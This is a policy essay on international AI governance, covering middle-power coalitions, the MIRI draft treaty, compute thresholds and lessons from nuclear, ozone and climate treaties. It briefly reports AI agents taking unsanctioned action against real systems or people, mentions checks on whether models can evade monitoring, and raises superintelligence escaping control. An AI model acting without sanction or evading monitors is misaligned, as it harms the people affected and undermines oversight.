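In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the AI policy analyst Anton Leicht grants that this plan is realistic about how much pressure it would take to change American or Chinese policy. He still considers it impossible to sell, because middle powers differ politically and each would gain a lot by defecting. Washington could offer one government good terms on chips, trade or defence, and that government's departure would make it harder for the others to stay. Penalties for leaving might help, but governments would have to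 accept them before knowing how much pressure they would face.

Middle powers would have more leverage if they built advanced AI themselves. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that they pool researchers, specialised data and some of the training work. But Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers can come close to matching that spending. It recommends that they concentrate on uses where security and local control matter more than price. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), Anton Leicht and the policy writer Dean Ball likewise advise middle powers to compete in adopting frontier AI.

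### What a group can usefully start without the great powers

The case for starting with a small group assumes that the willing states can do something useful by themselves and that the others will later come to share their goals. How well the first assumption holds for AI depends on which rule the group adopts.

Safety testing suits a small starting group best, because what one government learns about a model is useful to the others whether or not anyone else joins, and members can share the cost. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Any government whose hospitals or banks use similar agents would want to know about this. Shared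 testing still depends on developers giving early access, unless members can require it.

Members could also use procurement, by agreeing that their public bodies will buy only AI systems that have passed a common test. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) makes a broader case for using purchasing, audits and insurance to reward safer products. None of this requires a treaty with the United States or China, and passing the test would become more valuable with each new member. The main limit is that a developer can give up public contracts if meeting the conditions costs more than the contracts are worth.

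Rules for whole markets are stronger, but it is disputed whether they reach developers abroad. The EU's data protection law changed practice well beyond Europe because companies found it cheaper to rebuild their systems once than to run two versions. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph's argument that AI is different because a company can sell the same model everywhere and just give European customers more paperwork. Iradukunda, however, argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and that the companies that signed the code would follow it everywhere because making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

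Both can be right about different rules. A duty to publish documents is easier to confine to one market than a duty to make a model refuse certain requests or to secure it against theft. Leicht doubts that the EU could enforce even those duties if they became burdensome, since developers could ask the American government to retaliate. He thinks such rules worked when few politicians were watching, which is no longer the case with AI.

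The willing group is also less committed than a count of its AI provisions would suggest. Schwab and colleagues examined nineteen countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer by their definition. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting some uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents. Yet only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the official evaluation bodies have the power to act on what they find. However, Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample, so a group limited to rich countries could exclude some of the most willing states.

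Middle powers could start filling the gaps in existing arrangements before they ask anyone else to join. If a dozen of them adopted a binding duty to submit models for testing before they enter the market, that obligation would be stronger than any in the summit declarations. It would also give later members a rule to accept, which the existing clubs lack.

Limits on frontier training do not fit the model. The keen states in an environmental agreement usually produce some of the pollution and can cut their own, and governments that made weapons treaties without the major military powers could at least give up weapons of their own. Most middle powers have no frontier training to cut, so a promise not to do it would hardly change their behaviour, and the agreement would be shallow however strict its text. American and Chinese companies would carry on training, and everyone would remain exposed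 to the risks. A coalition could try to change this with export controls or sanctions, but its success would then depend on coercing the great powers.

The evidence on whether other states' wishes are converging is mixed. Lawfare reports that G7 leaders at their 2025 summit concentrated on adopting AI and supplying it with energy, and left out harms such as AI-assisted biological threats. The Paris summit had already moved that way. By late 2026 Washington and Beijing had agreed on an incident channel, but neither had accepted outside checks. The founders in the table could count on every state wanting more over time, but a group that formed after the Seoul summit would have seen some likely recruits move away from it.

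A crisis might lead a powerful state to drop its refusal. In 2026 Chatham House argued that emergencies weaken vetoes, citing the nuclear safety rules that followed the Chernobyl disaster and the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A group that already had a working test and an agreed way to report incidents could offer them to other states at such a moment. This seems a better reason to start a group than the hope that states will gradually come to want the same things, though this preparation would help only if the crisis left time to admit new members.

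Even some of the strongest advocates of limits on AI training would begin with the United States and China rather than with whichever states are willing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence. The two countries would be the first members of its council, because the drafters regard them as the main countries whose participation any such agreement needs.

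## The view that the great powers must agree on the whole at once

Supporters of a comprehensive deal think that if a limit on AI training leaves out any capable developer, it mainly gives that developer time to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, gives rough estimates of how long that would take. If only the United States stopped advancing its AI, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but everyone else remained free to continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

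The drafters also think there is no time to proceed step by step. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a limit has to be in place before anyone trains such a model. Once one exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. While they negotiate each step, AI chips spread to more places, and governments may build secret facilities that those enforcing a later treaty would have to find.

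Whether this view convinces someone depends mostly on how likely they think a catastrophe is. The drafters fear that superintelligence would end in human extinction and consider even a 10 percent chance of that unacceptable. A government that put the chance at one in ten thousand would have little reason to give up the economic gains or admit foreign inspectors. For that government, smaller agreements on testing or incidents would make more sense.

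### What the MIRI draft would require

The draft limits the computing used to train a model as a second-best alternative to limiting what the model can do, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report with all code and data, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and only techniques on an approved list |
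| Above 10^24 | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

Inspectors could enforce these limits only if they knew where the chips were. Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. A cluster of that size takes about a week to perform 10^22 operations and would need roughly two years for a run at the banned level, so smaller clusters could stay in private hands without much risk.

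The United States and China would run the system through a council in which each has a veto. A technical body would do the daily work, and its head could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency. The tighter limits would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved them. Members would start with export controls and sanctions against countries that stayed out or broke the rules, and could go on to disrupt their AI work by other means.

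This would put the agreement near the top of the scales for obligation and precision, and it would require extraordinary mutual access. Chinese inspectors could refuse permission for a medium-sized training run at an American university, and American inspectors could do the same in China.

The drafters admit that the political will for this does not exist, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the rest in stages, as earlier arms control did. This brings them closer to the gradualists than their argument about time suggests. The main difference is that they would write the final text first, so that governments could judge whether each step leads to it.

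### A treaty that triggers checks and a treaty that ends

A less demanding proposal would let development continue unless an audit found a serious problem. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, call it a conditional AI safety treaty. It would apply once a developer trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security against theft and its risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable.

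States might sign this treaty more readily because nobody has to stop on the day it enters into force. But it relies on tests that cannot yet establish whether a model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues report that the British institute itself believes its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. They also cite the researcher Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that passes might answer hard questions about biology and still be of no use to someone trying to make a weapon.

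When the evidence is this inconclusive, whoever bears the burden of proof will usually lose. Righetti assumes that governments must show a model to be dangerous, and he wants tests convincing enough to do that. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead make developers provide evidence that their models are safe. Under the first rule the treaty would seldom pause anything, while under the second it might work much like a ban. Negotiators would have to choose between them, and this choice could matter more than the level of the threshold.

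The institutes would also need new legal powers, since few can stop a company even at home, let alone at the request of foreign officials.

An agreement to limit AI development also has to specify when the limit ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specified the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled. Their exit terms are mostly for states that want to leave early. The United States used such terms to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and other governments still dispute North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, one member's notice of withdrawal ended the treaty for all members two years after the notice.

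Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit training compute, and he recommends three terms:

- The agreement runs for five years, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for raising the limit. They must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society.
- If the parties cannot agree on those conditions in time, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.
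- A state may leave after extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice.

The notice period is short so that members are free to respond before a rival outside the agreement overtakes them. Developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months. If every capable state had joined, Finke would include no right to withdraw.

The conditions for raising the limit are harder to write than the dates. A rule that the limit rises after a period without AI accidents would be simple to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an accident. A panel of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments may not accept its verdict on something so important to them. Finke therefore leaves the conditions until later. The ozone convention put off its restrictions while scientists studied the problem, whereas this agreement would restrict AI at once and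 settle the terms for relaxing the restrictions later.

A weakness of his timetable is that the limit lapses if the parties agree on nothing, so the state keenest to resume development can wait for it to expire. Under the MIRI draft, the limits stay in place if the parties disagree. They are meant to last until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and either great power can block a looser limit. This protects the limits better, much as vetoes in the Security Council preserved the sanctions on Iraq, but it also gives both governments more reason to hesitate before signing.

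### How fast AI is moving

The most detailed evidence on pace comes from Anthropic, which gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about eleven weeks of access to its internal data and staff in 2026. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The real figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible.

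The estimate covers a single company and relies on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders largely have to trust METR's judgement. Still, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A treaty body that relied on what companies publish would probably have underestimated the pace too.

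This supports the case against waiting, but it is also a problem for comprehensive treaties. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years of intermittent talks to agree on START, their 1991 treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. If AI advanced at twice its earlier speed, nine years would bring eighteen years' worth of progress at the old rate. An agreement on everything usually takes longer to negotiate than one on a single issue. Advocates of a comprehensive treaty can reply that having a full draft ready would shorten the talks, which is a large part of the reason for writing one now.

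### What a compute limit would miss

Most Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to a figure from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Many took far fewer. A treaty that applied only above 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, would have missed these models, some of which were among the most capable in the world.

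Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about national law. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. Since June 2026 the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

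Kaplan's figure does not show that any of these models would have escaped the MIRI limit, which is a hundred times lower. But a fixed limit gets weaker as methods improve. The MIRI drafters use an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. The table shows how long it would take, at that rate, before developers could stay within each limit while training a model as capable as one that needs 10^26 operations today. The last column assumes improvement twice as fast, but it is only an illustration, because METR measured what models can do and not how efficiently companies train them.

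| Limit | Where it appears | Years at the estimated rate | Years at twice that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, for extra duties | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft, for its ban | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 10^23 | A proposed treaty that would reserve larger models for a joint laboratory | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil's proposed treaty | 10.5 | 5.2 |

The MIRI draft tries to stop this erosion by restricting the research that causes it. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training runs used no new methods. The drafters think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But if AI now accounts for most of the acceleration at a leading company, counting people is less informative than it used to be. Inspectors would also have to monitor what existing models are doing, and the drafters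 admit that controls of this kind would be more invasive.

Another measure could replace compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that the measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve problems. A Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of abilities and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137, so a limit on loss would have applied to GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

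Kaplan prefers to combine ability tests, checks on whether models can evade monitoring, independent auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next. This combination is harder to cheat than a single number, but a treaty that included it would have to give auditors a lot of discretion, which governments have so far refused to give anyone outside their own country.

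Any compute threshold that negotiators choose will need frequent revision, perhaps every couple of months according to one proposal that Scholefield and colleagues discuss. Epoch AI points out that as companies use more computing, a fixed threshold covers more models, so regulators must either cope with the larger number or raise the threshold. But better methods are a reason to lower it.

### How a treaty can keep up

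If every revision needed ratification, the limits would always be out of date. Governments had this problem in shipping under the 1960 convention for the safety of life at sea, which required two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment. They adopted several amendments from 1966 onwards, but none entered into force because too few governments accepted them.

The 1974 convention that replaced it treats silence as consent to most technical changes. Lawyers call this tacit acceptance, and it normally works as follows:

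1. A committee open to all parties adopts an amendment by two thirds of those present and voting.
2. Governments have two years to object, or as little as one year if the committee decides so.
3. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it counts as accepted.
4. Six months later, it binds every party except those that objected.

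In a treaty with 90 parties, for example, 31 would have to object to block the amendment, though fewer could block it if they had very large fleets. In December 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used the procedure to adopt new security rules for ships and ports. The rules came into force in July 2004, less than nineteen months later.

This is a good answer to the claim that any early AI agreement would be impossible to update. A modest treaty could put its tests and thresholds in a technical annex and change them without asking every parliament for approval. Eighteen months is still slow for AI. At the pace METR estimated, AI would advance about as much in that time as it used to in three years. The emergency power in the MIRI draft is much quicker, and the ozone treaties let a large majority tighten some limits for all parties.

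Tacit acceptance reduces delay but does little to overcome refusal. A government can object to an amendment simply by writing a letter. If an AI treaty copied the rule on tonnage but counted computing power instead, the United States could probably block any change by itself. The parties also need a detailed treaty to amend. The Council of Europe's convention contains no technical limits, and every party must accept a change to it.

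### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried once before to put a dangerous new technology under international control in a single agreement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the US plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every stage of atomic work that could threaten other countries, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect all other atomic work. Punishment for violations would be certain, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect violators. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

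The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. The plan kept the veto and left each state to punish violations under its own laws. A committee would work out controls later.

On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the plan needed Soviet cooperation and the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Talks continued for over a year. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections, but it never accepted international ownership. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

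Each side wanted the other to take the larger risk first. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the Americans still had their bombs, and the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone could check on Soviet work. Baruch's demand about the veto made the plan harder to accept, since Moscow expected to lose most votes in the UN of 1946. Dean Acheson, who had led the American committee behind an earlier version, thought the demand was a mistake. But better terms might not have helped much, because Stalin was already building a bomb and did not want to remain the only great power without one, and many Americans wanted to keep theirs.

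The MIRI draft avoids some of these problems. Both powers would declare their chips on the same timetable, and neither could outvote the other. That removes the objection about the veto, but the council could not punish either power without that power's consent, so each would have to rely on its own response to a violation by the other. The United States would still give up a lead, as it would have in 1946, and China would still have to let foreigners into places it keeps secret.

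The failure of the Baruch Plan does not prove that such plans must fail, and later events give gradualists little support. International inspections of nuclear material began only after 1957, and the first treaty to limit nuclear tests followed in 1963. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 30,000 nuclear weapons between them. Smaller agreements were possible, but they came too late to prevent the arms race that the plan was meant to stop.

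### Waiting for a crisis

Some people accept that the great powers will not agree now but expect a disaster to change their minds. Chatham House thinks lasting rules for AI may emerge only when the political harm of doing nothing clearly outweighs the burden of acting together. Few regulators currently have the computing resources to test frontier models independently, so they rely on what the companies tell them.

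The aftermath of Chernobyl shows how quickly a crisis can lead to an international agreement. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government announced the accident only two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the accident, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a convention on early notification. It entered into force the next month, and the Soviet Union ratified it before the end of the year. A state that has a nuclear accident must now promptly report what happened, when and where to the agency and to any country that the radiation might seriously affect.

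The agency had issued voluntary guidelines on the same subject in 1985, so the drafters had a text to start from. This is evidence that it helps to prepare texts before anyone wants them, and some evidence that soft law helps too.

But the convention left out nearly everything that might have prevented the accident. It set no safety standards for reactors and gave nobody the right to inspect them. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remained voluntary. The state where an accident happens judges whether the radiation could matter to its neighbours, and there is no set penalty for keeping quiet. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of power reactors until 1994, and its members only review each other's reports. After the crisis, governments quickly accepted a duty to warn, which required little of them, but they made barely any progress on oversight.

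A serious AI incident could plausibly do the same for the channel between Washington and Beijing, which neither side is obliged to use. Limits on training would require the two governments to give up far more. The MIRI drafters would add that a crisis helps only if people survive it with enough control to negotiate, and they do not expect people to do so if a superintelligence escapes control.

Governments may also find it harder to agree on what happened. In 1986 any country with a radiation detector could confirm that something had gone wrong upwind. After an AI incident, most of the evidence might be in one company's records, and Chatham House warns that governments increasingly disagree about basic facts and about who can be trusted to establish them. Washington and Beijing could spend the months after a disaster arguing over whose model caused it.

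## Whether early agreements change what states want: ozone and climate

The Chernobyl disaster changed what governments would accept, at least for a few months. Gradualists claim that agreements can do the same without a disaster. Their case depends on that claim because, in the worked example of a holdout state, a weak first rule helps only if living under it makes the holdout want a stricter one.

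The ozone and climate treaties are probably the best comparison available. Each began with a framework convention that required no specific cuts and that almost every state joined. Governments later banned most of the chemicals that destroy ozone. But 34 years after the climate convention, international law does not require any state to keep its carbon dioxide emissions below a particular level.

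### How a vague convention became a ban

Industry used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were cheap and safe to handle. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Their claim was still a theory in March 1985, when governments adopted the Vienna Convention. Governments promised only to take "appropriate" measures, do joint research and share information, as DeSombre recounts in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000).

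A separate resolution probably mattered more than the convention's text. It authorised the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to reopen talks after a workshop on the science and the costs of controls, aiming for a binding protocol by 1987. *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), which draws on a book by the American negotiator Richard Benedick, reports that the United States and its allies introduced the resolution at the last moment. European industry opposed it and many governments were "at best unenthusiastic", but Denmark, West Germany and the Netherlands helped it pass. Such deadlines can still be missed, as the one for shared AI risk thresholds was.

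The Montreal Protocol followed on schedule in September 1987. Its first cuts were moderate, but governments soon replaced them with bans. The table gives the limits for industrialised countries, omitting a few exemptions for essential uses. Developing countries had about ten more years to meet them.

| Meeting | Main CFCs | Halons (used to put out fires) |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of the 1986 level by 1999 | Freeze |
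| London, 1990 | None by 2000 | None by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None by 1996 | None by 1994 |

The drafters made tightening easier by making the 50 percent cut the default. Under the original text, published by Britain's FCDO (1990), the cut would apply unless two thirds of the parties voting, accounting for at least two thirds of all parties' consumption, decided otherwise. The United States consumed about 30 percent of the world total, according to a ratification paper from the US Department of State, so it could have kept the cut in place with little or no help from other parties.

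The parties can also speed up cuts in chemicals that the treaty already covers, which the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) calls an adjustment. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can decide, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the rest. The decision binds every party, even those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice. The London adjustments took effect in a little over eight months, by the dates in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The Copenhagen adjustments took ten months, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

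### Why reluctant governments and companies moved

These procedures let governments tighten the rules quickly, but they don't explain why so many wanted to. In the United States, some of President Reagan's more conservative advisers opposed the protocol, but he sided with its supporters. Records in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that his economic team found that doing nothing would cost far more than a ban would cost industry.

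How far the United States would go still depended on what each chemical was used for. The Domestic Policy Council's *Proposed Guidance for Ozone Protocol Negotiations* recommended covering a broad range of chemicals but going no further than a freeze on halons, because the armed forces used them.

American industry changed its position before the Montreal Protocol existed. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, had stopped looking for most substitutes around 1980. DeSombre reports that it started again in 1986, once the Vienna Convention was in place and talks on a protocol were under way. That September, DuPont and a major industry lobby supported limits, according to a timeline from NJIT, a university in New Jersey. They expected strict American rules in any case and didn't want foreign competitors to escape them. International limits would also create a worldwide market for substitutes.

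That market mattered because many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, and few customers would have paid that much voluntarily. American taxes then tripled the price of many of the old chemicals by the mid-1990s, closing much of the gap. The first binding rule therefore made the next one easier to accept, which is good evidence for the gradualist view. But the convention was only one new influence on DuPont in 1986. Scientists had reported an ozone hole over Antarctica the year before, and Congress was likely to act.

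New evidence also moved DuPont further than the protocol had. In March 1988 the company's chairman refused a request to stop making CFCs. The same month, a scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. Three weeks after the refusal, DuPont announced that it would stop as substitutes became available, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The protocol still required only a 50 percent cut.

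China and India had different reasons to refuse. They used few CFCs, had done little to cause the problem and wanted cheap refrigeration. By one estimate, they would account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008. A ten-year delay was not enough to persuade them to join. The threat of losing trade also failed, because both could make the chemicals themselves.

China joined the Montreal Protocol soon after the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, and India joined in 1992. Through the fund, richer countries pay poorer ones for the extra cost of complying. Developing and industrialised countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. By July 2007 donors had paid in $2.27 billion.

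The fund also rewarded some bad behaviour. China asked it to pay for converting one halon plant while building others, and the committee had to change its rules to prevent this. The main change for China and India was that agreeing became less expensive. There is much less evidence that the Vienna Convention had persuaded either country to care more about ozone.

### What the climate treaties made binding

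The 1992 climate convention had a similar design. The United States was the first industrialised country to ratify it, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*. But the convention's parties never agreed on a rule for voting on matters of substance, because Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority voting. The parties have applied their draft rules of procedure without that rule since 1995, so decisions need consensus.

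| Agreement | Legally binding | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Climate convention, 1992 | General measures and emissions reports | Any specific cut |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Emission limits for industrialised parties, at first for 2008 to 2012 | Any cut by developing countries |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Nothing | National pledges |
| Cancún Agreements, 2010 | No emission limits | National pledges, now within the UN process |
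| Paris Agreement, 2015 | A new national target every five years, measures to pursue it, and regular reports | The size of the target and whether the state meets it |

In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting developing countries' emissions in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted five months later, set limits only for industrialised countries. The Clinton administration signed it but never asked the Senate for its consent, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

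Kyoto also failed to keep some of its members committed. Canada had to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but they were about 25 percent above that level in 2005, and Canada later withdrew. A second set of limits covered a smaller group of states from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that made those limits binding entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day they expired.

The summits in Copenhagen and Cancún showed that a consensus rule does not give every state the same veto. In 2009 the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa negotiated the Copenhagen Accord among themselves. Several smaller states objected, so the conference took note of it without adopting it. A year later in Cancún, only Bolivia objected to a package with much of the same content. The Mexican chair ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto and declared the package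 adopted. She could do this because the deal lost little without Bolivia.

In Paris in 2015, eighteen years after the Senate's 95–0 vote, negotiators changed the climate agreement to avoid needing the Senate's consent. Near the end of the talks, American lawyers noticed that the draft said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. They insisted on "should", since a binding target would probably have required that consent, and the hosts changed the word as a technical correction.

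This let the United States join without the Senate's approval, but also let later presidents leave the same way. The first Trump administration left the Paris Agreement on 4 November 2020, and President Biden rejoined on 19 February 2021, as 21st Century Chronicle reports. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second exit took effect a year later, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025).

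In January 2026 Trump ordered American withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the climate convention, according to WRI's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The United States gave formal notice on 27 February, and the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) lists the exit date as 27 February 2027. No other country has announced that it will leave. American policy has changed with elections much more than with the treaties, so three decades of membership seem to have done little to settle what the country wants.

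### The summit that preferred no text

The climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 ended without an overarching agreement. Vasilopoulos's *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* calls it the first summit since Copenhagen to end without one. Russia and 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia opposed any explicit mention of phasing out fossil fuels. The EU, Britain, Panama, Norway and others rejected a draft that did not mention fossil fuels. The conference still adopted decisions on separate subjects, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

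The ambitious states resisted the weak draft, although a simple reading of Underdal's law suggests they should have accepted it as better than nothing. They already had a fallback they preferred, because all the parties had agreed in Dubai in 2023 to a non-binding transition away from fossil fuels. The Irish minister who spoke for the EU refused to negotiate "backward in time". Even a non-binding agreement can apparently help states resist a weaker successor, but this one did not make Saudi Arabia willing to repeat the promise, let alone strengthen it.

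Expected warming has fallen during these years. According to CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement*, the last draft in Antalya put it at just over 2.5°C if countries carried out all their current plans, compared with more than 4°C before the Paris Agreement. UNEP's estimate on current trends is 2.8°C. Paris may deserve some of the credit, because it made governments write and revise national plans. But solar panels, wind turbines and batteries also became much cheaper, largely because of subsidies and mass production in a few countries. The projections cannot show how much each contributed.

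### Barrett's case for trade measures

The economist Scott Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty must attract broad participation, make its members comply, and require deep cuts, all at the same time. Improving one can easily damage another. After the United States rejected Kyoto, for example, Canada and Japan demanded more generous accounting for their forests before they would ratify, and the treaty kept its members but required less of them.

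He attributes much of Montreal's success to its limits on trade. The original text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force. A ban on products containing the chemicals would follow. But the parties could exempt a non-party that met the treaty's limits and reported its data, so a state could stay out for political reasons and keep trading if it cut its use of CFCs.

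An invented example shows why such a ban can work suddenly. Suppose there are eleven countries, and each values its trade with every other country at 1. Joining the treaty costs a country 4, and members do not trade with outsiders. If seven countries are members, an eighth would lose 7 by joining (4 plus its trade with the three other outsiders) and 7 by staying out (its trade with the seven members). Once an eighth joins, each remaining outsider would lose 6 by joining and 8 by staying out, so all of them have a reason to join.

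| Cost of joining | What might explain it | Members needed among the other ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | No good substitute | 8 |
| 2 | A cheaper substitute | 7 |
| 0 | A fund covers the whole cost | 6 |

Barrett reports that the parties never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because carrying it out would have served the members' own interests. Without a ban, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and exported CFCs back to members.

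Kyoto's main penalty was much less credible. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in the first period had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next. But the country had to agree to its own limit for the next period, so it could ask for one 130 tonnes looser. It could also miss the second target and carry the penalty forward again.

The main objection to Barrett's account of Montreal comes from the record of China and India. DeSombre argues that trade limits could not bring in large countries that made their own CFCs, because those countries could have formed a trading bloc outside the treaty. In the example, this is the case where too few countries have joined for the threat to work. Trade limits worked on small importers, but the fund was needed to bring in the large producers. Barrett also credits the fund, so the two disagree mostly about emphasis.

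The method is also hard to apply to carbon. Almost every product takes energy to make, and producing two identical goods in the same country can cause very different emissions. Barrett himself warns that a threat severe enough to change a country's whole energy policy may not be credible, and that other countries could see it as illegitimate and retaliate. For these reasons he recommends separate agreements for individual gases and industries, each with its own means of enforcement. The EU has since gone some way towards this by putting a carbon price on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods.

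Statistical support for his view is limited. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries that liberalised trade ratified amendments to the Montreal Protocol faster. This fits the idea that trade gives countries a reason to join, but governments that open their markets may also be more willing to join treaties in general.

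### Separating the causes

Ozone and climate differ in so many ways that comparing the two regimes as wholes cannot show which cause mattered most. A small number of companies made CFCs, for a limited range of uses, and they were well placed to sell the replacements. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and a coal company can't easily switch to making solar panels. Two narrower comparisons hold more conditions constant.

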